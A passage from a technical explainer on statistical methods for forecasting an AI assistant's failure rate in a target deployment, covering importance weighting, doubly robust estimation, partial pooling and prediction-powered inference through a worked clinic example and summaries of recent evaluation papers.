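When the evidence supports several mixes, the evaluator can report a forecast for each. Because the forecast is a weighted sum, any blend of two mixes gives a forecast between theirs. If the clinic is confident that its true mix is a blend of the two above, it can plan for a rate between 6.5% and 9.0%, allowing for sampling error.

Benchmark makers could help by publishing results for typical uses. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes deployment-weighted scores for a few standard settings and lists what existing benchmarks would need to produce them. MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts, would need information on the mix of prompts in deployment. Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare models on their own prompts, is closer to real use but reflects the people who visit the site, so it would need weights for the target population.

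### Importance weights

Cells work well for a few yes-or-no features. For features such as age, message length or the text itself, the evaluator can give each conversation its own *importance weight*, which is the density of its features $x$ in the target population divided by their density in the source data:

$$\omega(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)} \qquad\qquad \hat R = \frac{\sum_i \omega(x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i \omega(x_i)}$$

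Each cell's weight is the clinic's share of conversations in that cell divided by the benchmark's share. The four weights are 0.14, 2, 1.05 and 50. The benchmark's 70, 20, 95 and 15 failures then count as 10, 40, 100 and 750, or 900 weighted failures in 10,000 conversations, which is the same 9.0%. The forecast depends heavily on a few grades. The 15 failures in the last cell make up five-sixths of the weighted total, and changing one grade in that cell moves the forecast by half a percentage point.

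For text, nobody knows the two densities, but an evaluator can estimate their ratio by training a classifier to tell clinic messages from benchmark messages. If the training data hold equal numbers of each, and the classifier gives a message a 90% probability of coming from the clinic, the message's weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9. A classifier that relies on the clinic's name or opening hours will separate the two sets almost perfectly and produce extreme weights unrelated to failure. The evaluator should therefore give the classifier only features that could affect whether the model fails.

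### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, define the *effective sample size* as the number of cases drawn directly from the target that would give an estimate of the same precision. Analysts usually approximate it with a formula that uses only the weights:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \omega_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2}$$

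For the clinic, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to about 256,000, so the formula gives about 390. The 10,000 graded conversations therefore appear to be equivalent to about 390 from the clinic.

The definition gives a smaller number, about 256. A random sample of $n$ clinic conversations with a 9% failure rate would estimate that rate with a variance of 0.09 × 0.91/$n$, which matches the forecast's actual standard error of 1.79 points at that sample size.

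The two numbers differ because the formula assumes that every conversation's outcome has the same variance, $\sigma^2$, which cancels in Owen's (2018) derivation in *Monte Carlo*. A yes-or-no outcome with failure rate $r$ has variance $r(1-r)$, which is 0.1275 in the cell with the weight of 50 but 0.0819 for a conversation drawn at random from the clinic. The heavily weighted conversations are also the most variable, so the formula overstates how much information they provide.

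The formula can also understate precision. Suppose the clinic also forecasts refusals, and the assistant refuses 1% of health questions from second-language writers and 10% of everything else. The formula still gives 390 because the weights are unchanged. Matching this forecast's precision, however, would take about 1,700 direct draws. Elvira and colleagues warn that the same weighted sample can work well for estimating one quantity and be disastrous for another, and that the formula cannot be used to detect this because it ignores the outcome. It is safer to report the standard error and use the formula only as a quick check for extreme weights.

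### Doubly robust estimators

Weighting goes wrong if the weights are wrong. An alternative is to fit an *outcome model* $\hat m(x)$ that predicts the probability of failure from a conversation's features, apply it to ungraded messages from the clinic, and average the predictions. That goes wrong if the predictions are wrong. A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two:

$$\hat R_{DR} = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j \in \text{target}} \hat m(x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i \in \text{source}} \hat\omega(x_i)\,\big[y_i - \hat m(x_i)\big]$$

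The first term is the average prediction for $n_T$ clinic messages. The second uses the $n_S$ graded benchmark conversations to measure how far the predictions miss, with weights that make those conversations resemble the clinic's. If $r(x)$ is the true failure rate for conversations with features $x$, the transport assumption and a little algebra give the estimator's bias as

$$E_{\text{source}}\Big[\big(\hat\omega(x) - \omega(x)\big)\big(r(x) - \hat m(x)\big)\Big]$$

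The bias is the average of the error in the weights times the error in the predictions, so it is zero if either the weights or the predictions are right, and small if both are slightly wrong. For example, if the weights are all 10% too high and the predictions are all 10% too low, the forecast is 9.09% instead of 9.0%, a relative error of only 1%.

Suppose the evaluator's outcome model uses topic but ignores language, and predicts failure in 5.5% of conversations about health and 1.1% of those on other topics. This gives a forecast of 4.2% for the clinic. With correct weights, the second term adds 4.8 points and brings the forecast to the correct 9.0%. The forecast is also 9.0% if the outcome model has the right rate for every cell, even if all the weights are wrongly set to 1. But if both the outcome model and the weights ignore language, the second term is zero and the forecast stays at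 4.2%. Double robustness gives no protection when both models leave out the same feature or when the transport assumption fails.

The outcome model can also improve precision. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, shows that the plain weighted average varies partly because chance determines how many cases fall in each cell, and that subtracting predictions removes this variation. If the benchmark were a random sample from a source with known shares, and the evaluator divided the weighted failures by 10,000, the standard error would be 1.94 points. Good predictions for each cell would reduce it to 1.79, the same as for poststratification. The gain is small because most of the uncertainty lies within one cell.

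Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, use a similar correction to sharpen the rate within a cell. They have reliable grades for a random fraction $\pi$ of its cases and cheap signals, such as AI grades, for all of them. Their estimator adjusts the reliable average by the difference between the cheap signals in the graded sample and in the whole cell. A biased AI grader does no harm, because its bias appears in both averages and cancels. If the signals explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in the reliable grades, the variance falls by a factor of

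$$\frac{1}{1 - (1-\pi)R^2}$$

If clinicians graded 100 of 1,000 conversations, and AI grades explained half the variation, the estimate would be as precise as one based on 182 clinician grades alone. The benchmark's critical cell has only 100 conversations, so once clinicians have graded them all, $\pi$ is 1 and the AI grades add no precision. Zhang and colleagues tested the method for individual cells on eight benchmarks. They also derived a version for deployment-weighted scores but did not test it.

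### A test with imperfect personas

In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) tested doubly robust estimation on ratings of AI conversations. The source and target differed in both the conversations and the raters. In one experiment, the source conversations came from users asked to discuss controversial topics, and the target conversations came from users given no such instruction. The make-up of the source raters matched an existing group of paid raters, while that of the target raters matched the US population. Some raters also dropped out, so the researchers divided each weight by the probability that the rating would be completed.

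Their outcome model had help from *persona ratings*, which a language model produces when asked to rate as a person of a given age, race or education would. These are often poor imitations of human ratings, so the researchers treated them as one more feature for predicting the human rating. They also estimated the weights directly, by finding the function $\beta$ that minimises

$$E_{\text{source}}\big[\beta(x)^2\big] - 2\,E_{\text{target}}\big[\beta(x)\big]$$

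Leaving dropout aside, the minimum is at the ratio of the target density to the source density, so there is no need to estimate the two separately. The share of 95% intervals that contained the true average rating, across all the conditions they tried, was as follows:

| Method | Fully synthetic data | PRISM conversations | DICES conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted source ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
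| Reweighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Outcome model alone | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated in parts | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Reweighting alone was sometimes less accurate than not reweighting. On the PRISM conversations, rated from 1 to 100, it missed the true average by 25.5 points, while the unweighted ratings missed by 1.3. This is probably because the researchers did not divide by the sum of the weights. If estimated weights average 0.7 instead of 1, an average rating of 80 becomes 56. Dividing by the sum prevents this error, and poststratification with observed cell counts avoids it without this step.

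The results favour the combined method, but the data were partly artificial. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings for PRISM, and most of the persona ratings were true ratings with controlled errors added. On PRISM and DICES, the best method's intervals reached their stated coverage when persona and human ratings correlated at about 0.65 or higher. For real personas on DICES, the correlation was 0.43 with GPT-5 and 0.23 with GPT-4o mini. The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in both populations, and Guerdan and colleagues leave cases where this assumption fails to future work.

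### When even weights hide poor coverage

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found that a high effective sample size can accompany a useless estimate. Using 4,961 user prompts, they tried to predict how well several model configurations would score from one configuration's logged responses. They weighted each logged response by how much more likely another configuration was to produce it. The clinic's weights adjust for a change of users rather than a change of model, but the statistical problem is the same.

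For the configurations that differed from the logged one, the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual sample. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the resulting estimates still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One cause was unreliable weights. Even for a copy of the logged configuration, whose weights should all have been equal, the effective sample size was 26% of the actual sample. The other cause was poor coverage, since only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were typical of the other configurations.

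Smoothing makes weights more equal without adding any relevant cases, so the estimate can look more reliable than it is. Capping the weights can do the same. If the clinic's evaluator capped the largest weight at 5 instead of 50, the effective sample size would rise from 390 to about 3,460, but the forecast would fall from 9.0% to 4.1% because the cap removes most of the influence of the patients the clinic cares about.

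Landesberg and Narayan derive a floor for the standard error of any such weighted estimate. If a region holds a share $a$ of the target and a share $b$ of the source, and outcomes within it have a standard deviation of at least $\sigma$, then

$$SE \geq \frac{\sigma\,a}{\sqrt{b\,n}}$$

For the clinic's critical cell, $\sigma$ is 0.357, $a$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0.01 and $n$ is 10,000, which gives a floor of 1.79 points. The poststratified forecast is already at this floor, so better weights cannot improve it.

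Double robustness did not help in this study either, because coverage was so low that the weighted correction mostly added noise. The doubly robust method ordered 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for a simpler method that collected fresh responses from every configuration and scored them with a calibrated AI grader.

Landesberg and Narayan also recommend testing transport directly by grading about 50 to 200 cases in each new setting and checking whether the average prediction error is zero. Their check correctly flagged a configuration designed to be unhelpful, whose quality the AI grader had overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clinic could grade 100 of its own critical conversations and compare their failure rate with the benchmark's 15%. But this check would fail to detect a true rate of 25% more than half the time, so passing it would be weak evidence that the two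 rates agree.

### Scores and rankings

Reweighting may change a model's score without changing which model comes first. Hait reweighted the results of 15 language models on MMLU, whose questions cover 57 subjects. One version gave every subject equal weight, another weighted subjects by their number of questions, and a third doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The leading model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6%, and all 15 models kept the same rank in all three versions.

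The leader beat the runner-up in all 57 subjects, so no set of subject weights could have reversed their order. Hait also calls the three targets close perturbations of one benchmark's composition. Doubling the scientific subjects changes each subject's share by at most a factor of about 1.4 relative to equal weighting, while the clinic's largest weight is 50. The stable ranking is therefore little evidence about a shift as large as the clinic's.

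*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared models' simulated answers with people's in an experiment on affordable housing. Reweighting to the observed mix of respondents widened the gap between people and the closest model, Qwen, from 0.044 to 0.114 on the main measure, but Qwen remained the closest. A clinic choosing between two assistants might therefore reach the same decision with or without reweighting, but reweighting matters to a clinic deciding whether a 9% failure rate is safe enough, because that decision depends on the rate itself.

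Rankings can change when the target includes cases that the benchmark left out. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied a test in which models predict missing links in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Restoring the meanings that the benchmark had excluded reversed one of 15 comparisons between models on one measure of accuracy. The restored meanings made up 63% of the possible answers to an average question. The reversal did not occur on a second measure, and it disappeared when Li reweighted the restored meanings to match the benchmark's meanings in number of links. Li could run this test only because WordNet still holds the excluded meanings. Reweighting the benchmark's own entries could not have replaced the test, because the excluded meanings had no results to weight.

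## How closely to match: relevance against robustness

A benchmark more often has a few cases from a group than none at all. Suppose the benchmark's makers supply the users' ages, which the published data left out. Twelve of the 100 health conversations with second-language writers came from people over 70, and the assistant failed in three of the 12. The clinic, which has many elderly patients, now has two estimates of the assistant's failure rate for them, 15% from all 100 conversations and 25% from the 12. The 25% comes from users more like those patients, but its exact binomial 95% interval runs from about 5% to 57%.

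### Mr. Payne's controls

*There is Individualized Treatment. Why Not Individualized Inference?* (Liu and Meng, 2015) introduces this problem with a doctor who must choose a treatment for Mr. Payne, who is 50, weighs 200 pounds and exercises once a month. In a large clinical trial, a new treatment did better on average than the standard one. The trial's patients serve as *controls* for Mr. Payne, meaning that their known outcomes are used to predict his, but a 12-year-old girl in the trial is a poor control for him.

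If the doctor averages over everyone in the trial, people who respond differently from Mr. Payne distort the estimate. Matching patients to him more closely makes them more relevant but leaves fewer of them. The estimate then becomes less robust, meaning that a new sample or a slightly different assumption could change it a great deal. If she requires a match in every respect, she will have few or no patients left, and the estimate will depend on chance. Liu and Meng call this the *relevance–robustness trade-off*.

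They argue that statisticians face the same choice when they judge a method. To find out how often a 95% interval is right, a statistician can simulate many datasets with known answers, apply the method to each and count the successes. The simulated datasets serve as controls for the real one, and some resemble it more than others. A simulated benchmark with 40 people over 70 shows little about how well a method works with 12 such people. Fisher's advice to condition on the observed count amounts to keeping only the simulated benchmarks that also have 12.

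### When one more feature pays

For the doctor's version of the problem, Liu and Meng derive a formula for the costs and benefits of matching. Let $y$ be a patient's outcome, $\mu_r$ the true average outcome among people who match the patient on $r$ features, and $\hat\mu_r$ the trial's estimate of that average. The error from predicting $y$ with $\hat\mu_r$ has three parts:

$$y - \hat\mu_r = (y - \mu_{r+1}) + (\mu_{r+1} - \mu_r) + (\mu_r - \hat\mu_r)$$

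The first part is individual variation that remains even after matching on one more feature. The second is the error from ignoring that feature, and the third is sampling error. When we square both sides and average over patients, the products of different parts average to zero, leaving

$$E(y - \hat\mu_r)^2 = E(y - \mu_{r+1})^2 + E(\mu_{r+1} - \mu_r)^2 + E(\hat\mu_r - \mu_r)^2$$

If the doctor matches on the extra feature, the middle term disappears and the sampling error becomes that of the smaller group. Subtracting the new average squared error from the old one gives the net benefit of the extra feature:

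$$\underbrace{E(\mu_{r+1} - \mu_r)^2}_{\text{gain in relevance}} - \underbrace{\Big[E(\hat\mu_{r+1} - \mu_{r+1})^2 - E(\hat\mu_r - \mu_r)^2\Big]}_{\text{added estimation error}}$$

The same comparison works for a single group. The 25% failure rate from 12 conversations has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for the 15% rate from all 100. Using the smaller sample therefore adds 12.5² − 3.6², or about 143, to the squared error, and the square root of 143 is about 12. Matching on age therefore gives a better estimate for the over-70s only if their true failure rate differs from the cell's by more than about 12 points.

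The observed difference of 10 points is below the 12-point threshold, and it is also very uncertain. The assistant failed in 12 of the other 88 conversations (13.6%), so its failure rate was 11.4 points higher for the over-70s than for younger users, with a standard error of 13 points. If the evaluator has to choose between 25% and 15%, 15% is the better choice unless outside evidence points to a large effect of age. With four times as many conversations in the same proportions, the threshold would fall to 6 points.

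The threshold is different when the clinic wants a forecast for its whole service. If over-70s accounted for 12% of the clinic's health conversations with second-language writers, as in the benchmark, splitting the cell by age would leave the forecast at 9.0%. If they accounted for 40%, splitting would raise the forecast to 10.6% and its standard error from 1.8 to 2.7 points. At that share, splitting would reduce the expected squared error only if the true gap in failure rate between older and younger users exceeded about 15 points.

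Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with suitable statistics but gave no test of suitability, which the formula provides. But the gain in relevance depends on true averages that nobody knows. The formula also takes the features in a fixed order, and Liu and Meng say that putting the most important ones first is even harder. Meng and Xinran Li later developed a fuller mathematical theory of this choice.

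### When matching depends on a prior

Matching simulated datasets on an ancillary feature does not reduce robustness. In Liu and Meng's version of Cox's two-instrument example, two laboratories weigh an object, and chance decides which laboratory takes each measurement. A statistician can keep only the simulations with the observed split between the laboratories without assuming anything about the object's weight.

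If the statistician matches on the measurement itself, however, she can learn how accurate it is only if she already knows something about the quantity being measured. Suppose a single weighing gives 10 kilograms and she keeps only simulations that also gave 10. Their average error is the difference between 10 and the true weight she chose for the simulation, so it could be anything. But if she knows the object cannot weigh more than 9 kilograms, the reading must be at least 1 kilogram too high.

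A medical test shows how much this can matter. The test is positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, so it is wrong 10% of the time however many people are sick. A patient who has tested positive wants to know how often positive results are wrong. If a share $\pi$ of the people tested are sick, the answer is

$$\frac{0.1(1-\pi)}{0.1(1-\pi) + 0.9\pi}$$

This is 92% if 1% of people are sick, 50% if 10% are and 10% if half are. Over all possible values of $\pi$, it ranges from 0% to 100%. Restricting the calculation to positive results makes it more relevant to the patient, but the answer then depends on a *prior*, a probability assigned before seeing the patient's result.

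AI graders have the same problem. If a grader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, 52% of its flags are false alarms when the true failure rate is 2%, but only 18% are when the rate is 9%. Judging how far to trust a flag therefore requires an estimate of the failure rate.

Between these extremes, partial matching can at least show the direction of an error. Liu and Meng imagine a test that chooses between two hypotheses and is wrong 5% of the time whichever is true. It rejects the first hypothesis when the p-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be under that hypothesis, is at most 0.05. The observed p-value is 0.049, so the test rejects the first hypothesis, although in their example such data are more probable under it than under the second. The 5% error rate is too optimistic here because it also averages over much clearer cases, such as a p-value of 0.00000001. When they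 keep only simulations with evidence of similar strength, the error rate depends on how often each hypothesis is true, but for almost all reasonable degrees of matching, every possible error rate is above 5%.

Liu and Meng place the two main schools of statistics at opposite ends of this scale. A Bayesian analysis matches completely, using only simulated datasets identical to the real one, and requires a prior. An unconditional frequentist analysis, such as Neyman's, does no matching and uses every simulated dataset. They find it odd that the two most common answers are also the most extreme, and recommend closer matching when the model is more reliable. They have no general method for finding the best point in between.

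The doctor can sometimes get the prior from data. If 18% of her other patients tested positive, then about 10% of them are sick, because 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%. A positive result is then wrong about half the time. Statisticians call this approach *empirical Bayes*. The clinic can also use it, by estimating from data on many groups of users how much failure rates usually differ between groups.

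### Partial pooling

*Partial pooling* estimates a small group's rate as a weighted compromise between its own data and the data of similar groups. The standard version comes from Robert Fay and Roger Herriot, who used it in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places from survey data. For a group $g$ with an observed failure rate $\hat r_g$, the pooled estimate is

$$\gamma_g\,\hat r_g + (1-\gamma_g)\,m, \qquad \gamma_g = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_g}$$

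Here $m$ is the rate the other data predict for the group, $d_g$ is the square of the group's standard error, and $\sigma$ is the *between-group spread*, the standard deviation of the groups' true rates around their predicted rates. A group's own data get more weight if groups differ a lot or the group is large.

For the two age groups, with $m$ at 15%, the results are:

| Between-group spread | Weight on over-70s' own data | Estimate for over-70s | Weight on under-70s' own data | Estimate for under-70s |
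|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (full pooling) | 0% | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| 5 points | 14% | 16.4% | 65% | 14.1% |
| 15 points | 59% | 20.9% | 94% | 13.7% |
| Unlimited (no pooling) | 100% | 25% | 100% | 13.6% |

The compromise is more accurate on average than either extreme. If the 15% is exactly right and the spread is 5 points, the typical error for a group like the over-70s is 4.6 points with the compromise, 5 points with the 15% alone and 12.5 points with the group's own data alone. If the spread is 15 points, those errors are 9.6, 15 and 12.5 points.

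The estimate for the over-70s thus depends heavily on the spread. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, estimate the square of the spread by taking each group's squared distance from its predicted rate, subtracting the squared standard error, and averaging over the groups. They set negative results to zero. Here the difference is negative for both the over-70s (10² − 12.5²) and the younger users, so the formula gives full pooling and 15% for everyone. This shows only that the observed differences are no larger than chance would produce, and two groups are far too few to rule out a real spread of 15 points. Liu and Meng note that statisticians have no agreed minimum number of groups for such an estimate. The evaluator should therefore estimate the spread from dozens of comparable groups, or report results for several plausible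 values.

The formula also fails when a group has no failures, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the formula gives all the weight to the group's own 0%. If the true rate for the over-70s were 15%, about one in seven samples of 12 conversations would contain no failures. A *beta-binomial* model avoids the problem by treating the other data as extra conversations added to the group's own. A spread of 5 points around 15% is equivalent to 50 extra conversations with 7.5 failures. With three failures in 12, the estimate for the over-70s is then 10.5/62, or 16.9%. With none, it is 7.5/62, or 12.1%.

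Pooling also corrects for having searched through many groups. If the evaluator looked at age only because it showed the largest gap among 20 features, the 25% is probably too high, since groups often look extreme partly by chance. Liu and Meng describe this effect, the winner's curse, in studies that select genetic markers. Clinical trials that report results for 10 to 30 subgroups also tend to produce extreme estimates that readers read too much into. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports simulations in which pooling substantially reduced the average squared error across such subgroups.

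Pooling can lower the average error while making the estimate for an unusual group worse. Suppose the true failure rate for the over-70s is 40% and the assistant fails in five of their 12 conversations. With a spread of 5 points, the pooled estimate is only 18%. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that a standard pooling method for educational assessments pulled each racial group's state averages towards that group's overall average. Its own method, which adjusts how much each group borrows, produced intervals that contained the true value more often, especially for the smallest groups. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) lists how to borrow from other groups without erasing rare ones as one of the field's recurring problems. A clinic that worries most about underestimating harm to elderly patients should look at the 25% and its wide interval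 as well as the pooled figure.

### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Partial pooling is especially useful when the evaluator wants to match on several features. If the clinic splits its four cells by three age bands and two levels of schooling, it has 24 cells, and the 100 most relevant conversations are spread over six of them. *Multilevel regression with poststratification*, which Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little proposed in 1997, first estimates a rate for every cell with a model that shares information between cells. It then weights those rates by the cells' shares of the target population, as in ordinary poststratification.

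For the clinic, the model for cell $c$ could be

$$\log\frac{r_c}{1-r_c} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{topic}} + \beta_{\text{language}} + u_{\text{age}} + u_{\text{schooling}} + u_c$$

The left side is the log-odds of failure, which keeps every estimated rate between 0% and 100%. The $\beta$ terms are ordinary regression effects. Each $u$ term comes from a distribution centred on zero, and the model estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. This partially pools the effects of age, schooling and the individual cells.

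The last term, $u_c$, allows a cell to differ from what its separate features predict. A model with only topic and language effects would put the failure rate for health questions from second-language writers at about 12%, because it cannot represent how the two features combine. If cells typically differ from these predictions by 5 percentage points, the Fay–Herriot formula gives about two-thirds of the weight to the cell's own rate of 15%, so the estimate is about 14%.

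Wu and Stephenson (2023), in *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data*, report that in simulations the method has given more stable estimates and better coverage than classical survey methods, which makes it attractive for groups that surveys reach poorly. They also note that the model is hard to specify when there are many features, that cells with no cases need further assumptions, and that the results can be biased if a person's chance of being in the sample depends on the outcome.

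### Tests on language models

Fogliato and colleagues tested partial pooling on four small language models, including Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, and more than a dozen datasets. They drew 1,000 small samples from each dataset, estimated accuracy for each group (a topic or task), and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full dataset. They estimated each group's accuracy from its own results, from other groups using a regression, and by combining the two with Fay–Herriot weights. The combined estimates had an average squared error about 30% lower than estimates from the groups' own results and 20% lower than the regression estimates. Their intervals were about 20% narrower than those from the groups' own results, and in most cases contained the true value at least 90% of the time.

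Pooling sometimes made the estimates worse. On the text-generation tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks in which most groups have many questions, the pooled estimates had an average squared error of 0.0016, compared with 0.0010 for estimates based on each group's own results. The regression also gained little from the content of the questions, since removing the topic features hardly affected its accuracy. Removing the information about which model was answering had a larger effect.

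*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software from the UK AI Security Institute for partial pooling across tasks and subject areas, and recommends it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. Such small samples are common when AI agents carry out long tasks, because a single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared partial pooling with resampling whole groups of results. On a benchmark for agents, the estimated effect of extra reasoning changed only a quarter as much with the amount of data under partial pooling. Such models remain rare in AI evaluation, according to the paper. NIST applied a related type of statistical model to results from 22 language models and found similar accuracy estimates with narrower intervals, but the method required more assumptions.

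### Prediction-powered inference

Besides pooling information from other groups, an evaluator can use easily obtained information about the group itself, such as an AI grader's verdicts, as Zhang and colleagues do within a cell. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023, makes the same kind of correction with a random sample of reliable grades. Survey statisticians had long used its formula under the name "difference estimator".

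Suppose the clinic has 1,000 logged conversations with people over 70, and an AI grader marks 20% of them as failures. Clinicians grade a random 50 and find eight failures, or 16%, while the AI grader marks seven of the same 50, or 14%. The AI grader missed two percentage points in the sample, so the estimate for all 1,000 is 20% + 2% = 22%. The general formula is

$$\bar y_{\text{graded}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{graded}}\big)$$

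where $\bar y$ is the average reliable grade and $\bar f$ is the average cheap prediction. Prediction-powered inference sets $\lambda$ to 1. With $\lambda$ at 0, the cheap predictions have no effect and the estimate is 16%. A tuned version, which survey statisticians call the *generalized regression estimator*, chooses $\lambda$ according to how well the predictions track the reliable grades. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the estimate is 19%.

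*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) combines this correction with partial pooling. Its method, *prediction-powered smoothing*, computes the tuned estimate for each group and then applies the Fay–Herriot formula to the results. The predictions reduce each group's standard error, and their average within a group helps to predict the rate towards which the formula pulls that group's estimate. A second version also uses a taxonomy, so that each group's estimate draws most on data from groups in the same category.

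For their first test, Kawano and colleagues used 9,324 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results. The questions fall into 34 types of task within five benchmarks. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on each type from a random 10% of its results, about 27 questions per type, and repeated this 100 times. As cheap predictions they tried the answers of a small mathematics model, the answers of a small general model, and each question's historical difficulty, meaning the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

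| Method | Mathematics model | General model | Historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of graded questions only | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Tuned version | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Fay–Herriot on the graded averages | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Smoothing with the taxonomy | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

With weak predictions, untuned prediction-powered inference was worse than ignoring the predictions. Smoothing with the taxonomy was best in every column. With historical difficulty, smoothing on 10% of the questions had an error close to the plain average's 5.6 points on 20%.

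When Kawano and colleagues pulled the graded averages towards a common mean, without using any predictions, the error fell only from 8.2 to 8.0 points. The largest gains generally came from predicting the average for each type of task. The two weak predictors matched phi-4's results about equally well question by question, but the general model's averages were much better for predicting phi-4's averages. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its averages were wrong for whole benchmarks, and the taxonomy corrected much of that error. For the clinic, this suggests that pulling the estimate for the over-70s towards the cell's 15% will help less than pulling it towards a prediction based on what they ask and how an AI grader rates the answers.

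The second test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 responses from language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Kawano and colleagues treated the dataset as a service's traffic and estimated average satisfaction for 63 combinations of model and conversation type. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, predicted each rating, at a total cost of about six dollars. The plain average of a 10% sample, about 108 ratings per group, had a typical error of 2.5 points. Using tuned predictions from GPT-5 nano reduced the error to 2.4, and adding facts about each response, such as its length, reduced it to 2.1. Smoothing with the same information reduced it to 1.5. In the quarter of groups with the least precise data, the 95% intervals shrank from 15 points wide to 7.

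The improvement on PRISM may be larger than most services could achieve, because one of the facts about each response was whether the user had chosen it over others to continue the conversation. Users gave chosen responses an average of 82 points and the rest 54, so this fact alone is very informative. A clinic's app that shows one answer at a time would not have it.

The results have two limits for studying rare failures. In both tests, about 93% to 96% of the smoothed intervals contained the true value, but that is an average over groups, and coverage could be much lower for an unusual group. Kawano and colleagues also left out any group whose sampled grades all agreed, because its estimated standard error was zero. This rarely happened with phi-4's accuracy. With a 2% failure rate, however, 58% of groups with 27 conversations would have no failures in the sample, so the method as they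 tested it would give no estimate for most groups.

An evaluator can also use data from other groups without pulling the groups' final estimates toward each other. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) use other tasks to learn how to adjust automated predictions, then correct the adjusted predictions with reliable grades from the target task alone. Each task's interval therefore remains valid even if the tasks are very different, but the target task still needs its own reliable grades.

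### Choosing a method without knowing the true rates

The best method varied between the tests. On PRISM, the taxonomy helped when GPT-5 nano's predictions were the only extra information but hurt once the facts about each response were available. Kawano and colleagues could tell because they had every rating. A clinic has only its sample, so it has to use part of it to check estimates made from the rest.

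The usual way to do this is *cross-validation*. The evaluator divides the graded conversations into, say, five parts, makes an estimate from four, compares it with the average of the fifth, and repeats this for each part. But the average of the held-out part is also inaccurate. On PRISM, the plain average from the whole sample had a typical error of 2.5 points, so an average from a fifth of the sample has an error of about 5.6 points. An estimate that is off by 1.5 points will differ from the held-out average by about 5.8 points, so its error will look almost four times as large as it is.

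Kawano and colleagues subtract an estimate of this extra error. They also correct for a bias that arises because all five parts come from the same sample. If that sample happens to be too favourable, every part tends to be too, and methods that stay close to the sample's averages look better than they are. The corrected score adjusts for this with the covariance between each method's estimate and the plain average.

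They compared seven methods in 100 repeated samples from PRISM and chose between them in four ways:

| Way of choosing | True error of the chosen method | Reported error as a multiple of true error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected cross-validation | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Two separate samples, half each | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| Two separate samples, 80% and 20% | 1.68 | 3.54 |

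Ordinary cross-validation worked just as well for choosing a method, so an evaluator who only wants to do that does not need the correction. But a clinic also has to decide whether the estimates are accurate enough to act on, and an error estimate four times too high could lead it to pay for grading it doesn't need.

### When failures affect which cases reach the sample

All these results assume that conversations are selected at random for reliable grading. To show the effect of breaking this assumption, Kawano and colleagues drew samples from PRISM in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as chosen ones, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The correlation between a response's rating and its presence in the sample was only about 0.03, and the resulting bias was typical of an online survey that anyone can join. As the sample grew, the intervals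 narrowed but the bias did not shrink, so the intervals' coverage fell far below 95%.

A clinic would have the same problem if its staff reviewed conversations mainly after complaints. Suppose the true failure rate is 15% and failures are twice as likely as other conversations to be reviewed. About 26% of the reviewed conversations will then be failures. With 100 reviewed conversations, the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 35%. With 1,000, it narrows to about 23% to 29%, but the estimate is still about 11 percentage points too high.

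Prediction-powered inference does not solve this problem, because it uses the same biased sample to measure the prediction errors. GPT-5 nano rated chosen responses only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, while users rated them about 28 points higher. A sample with too many rejected responses therefore makes the predictions look too high, and the correction lowers the estimate too far.

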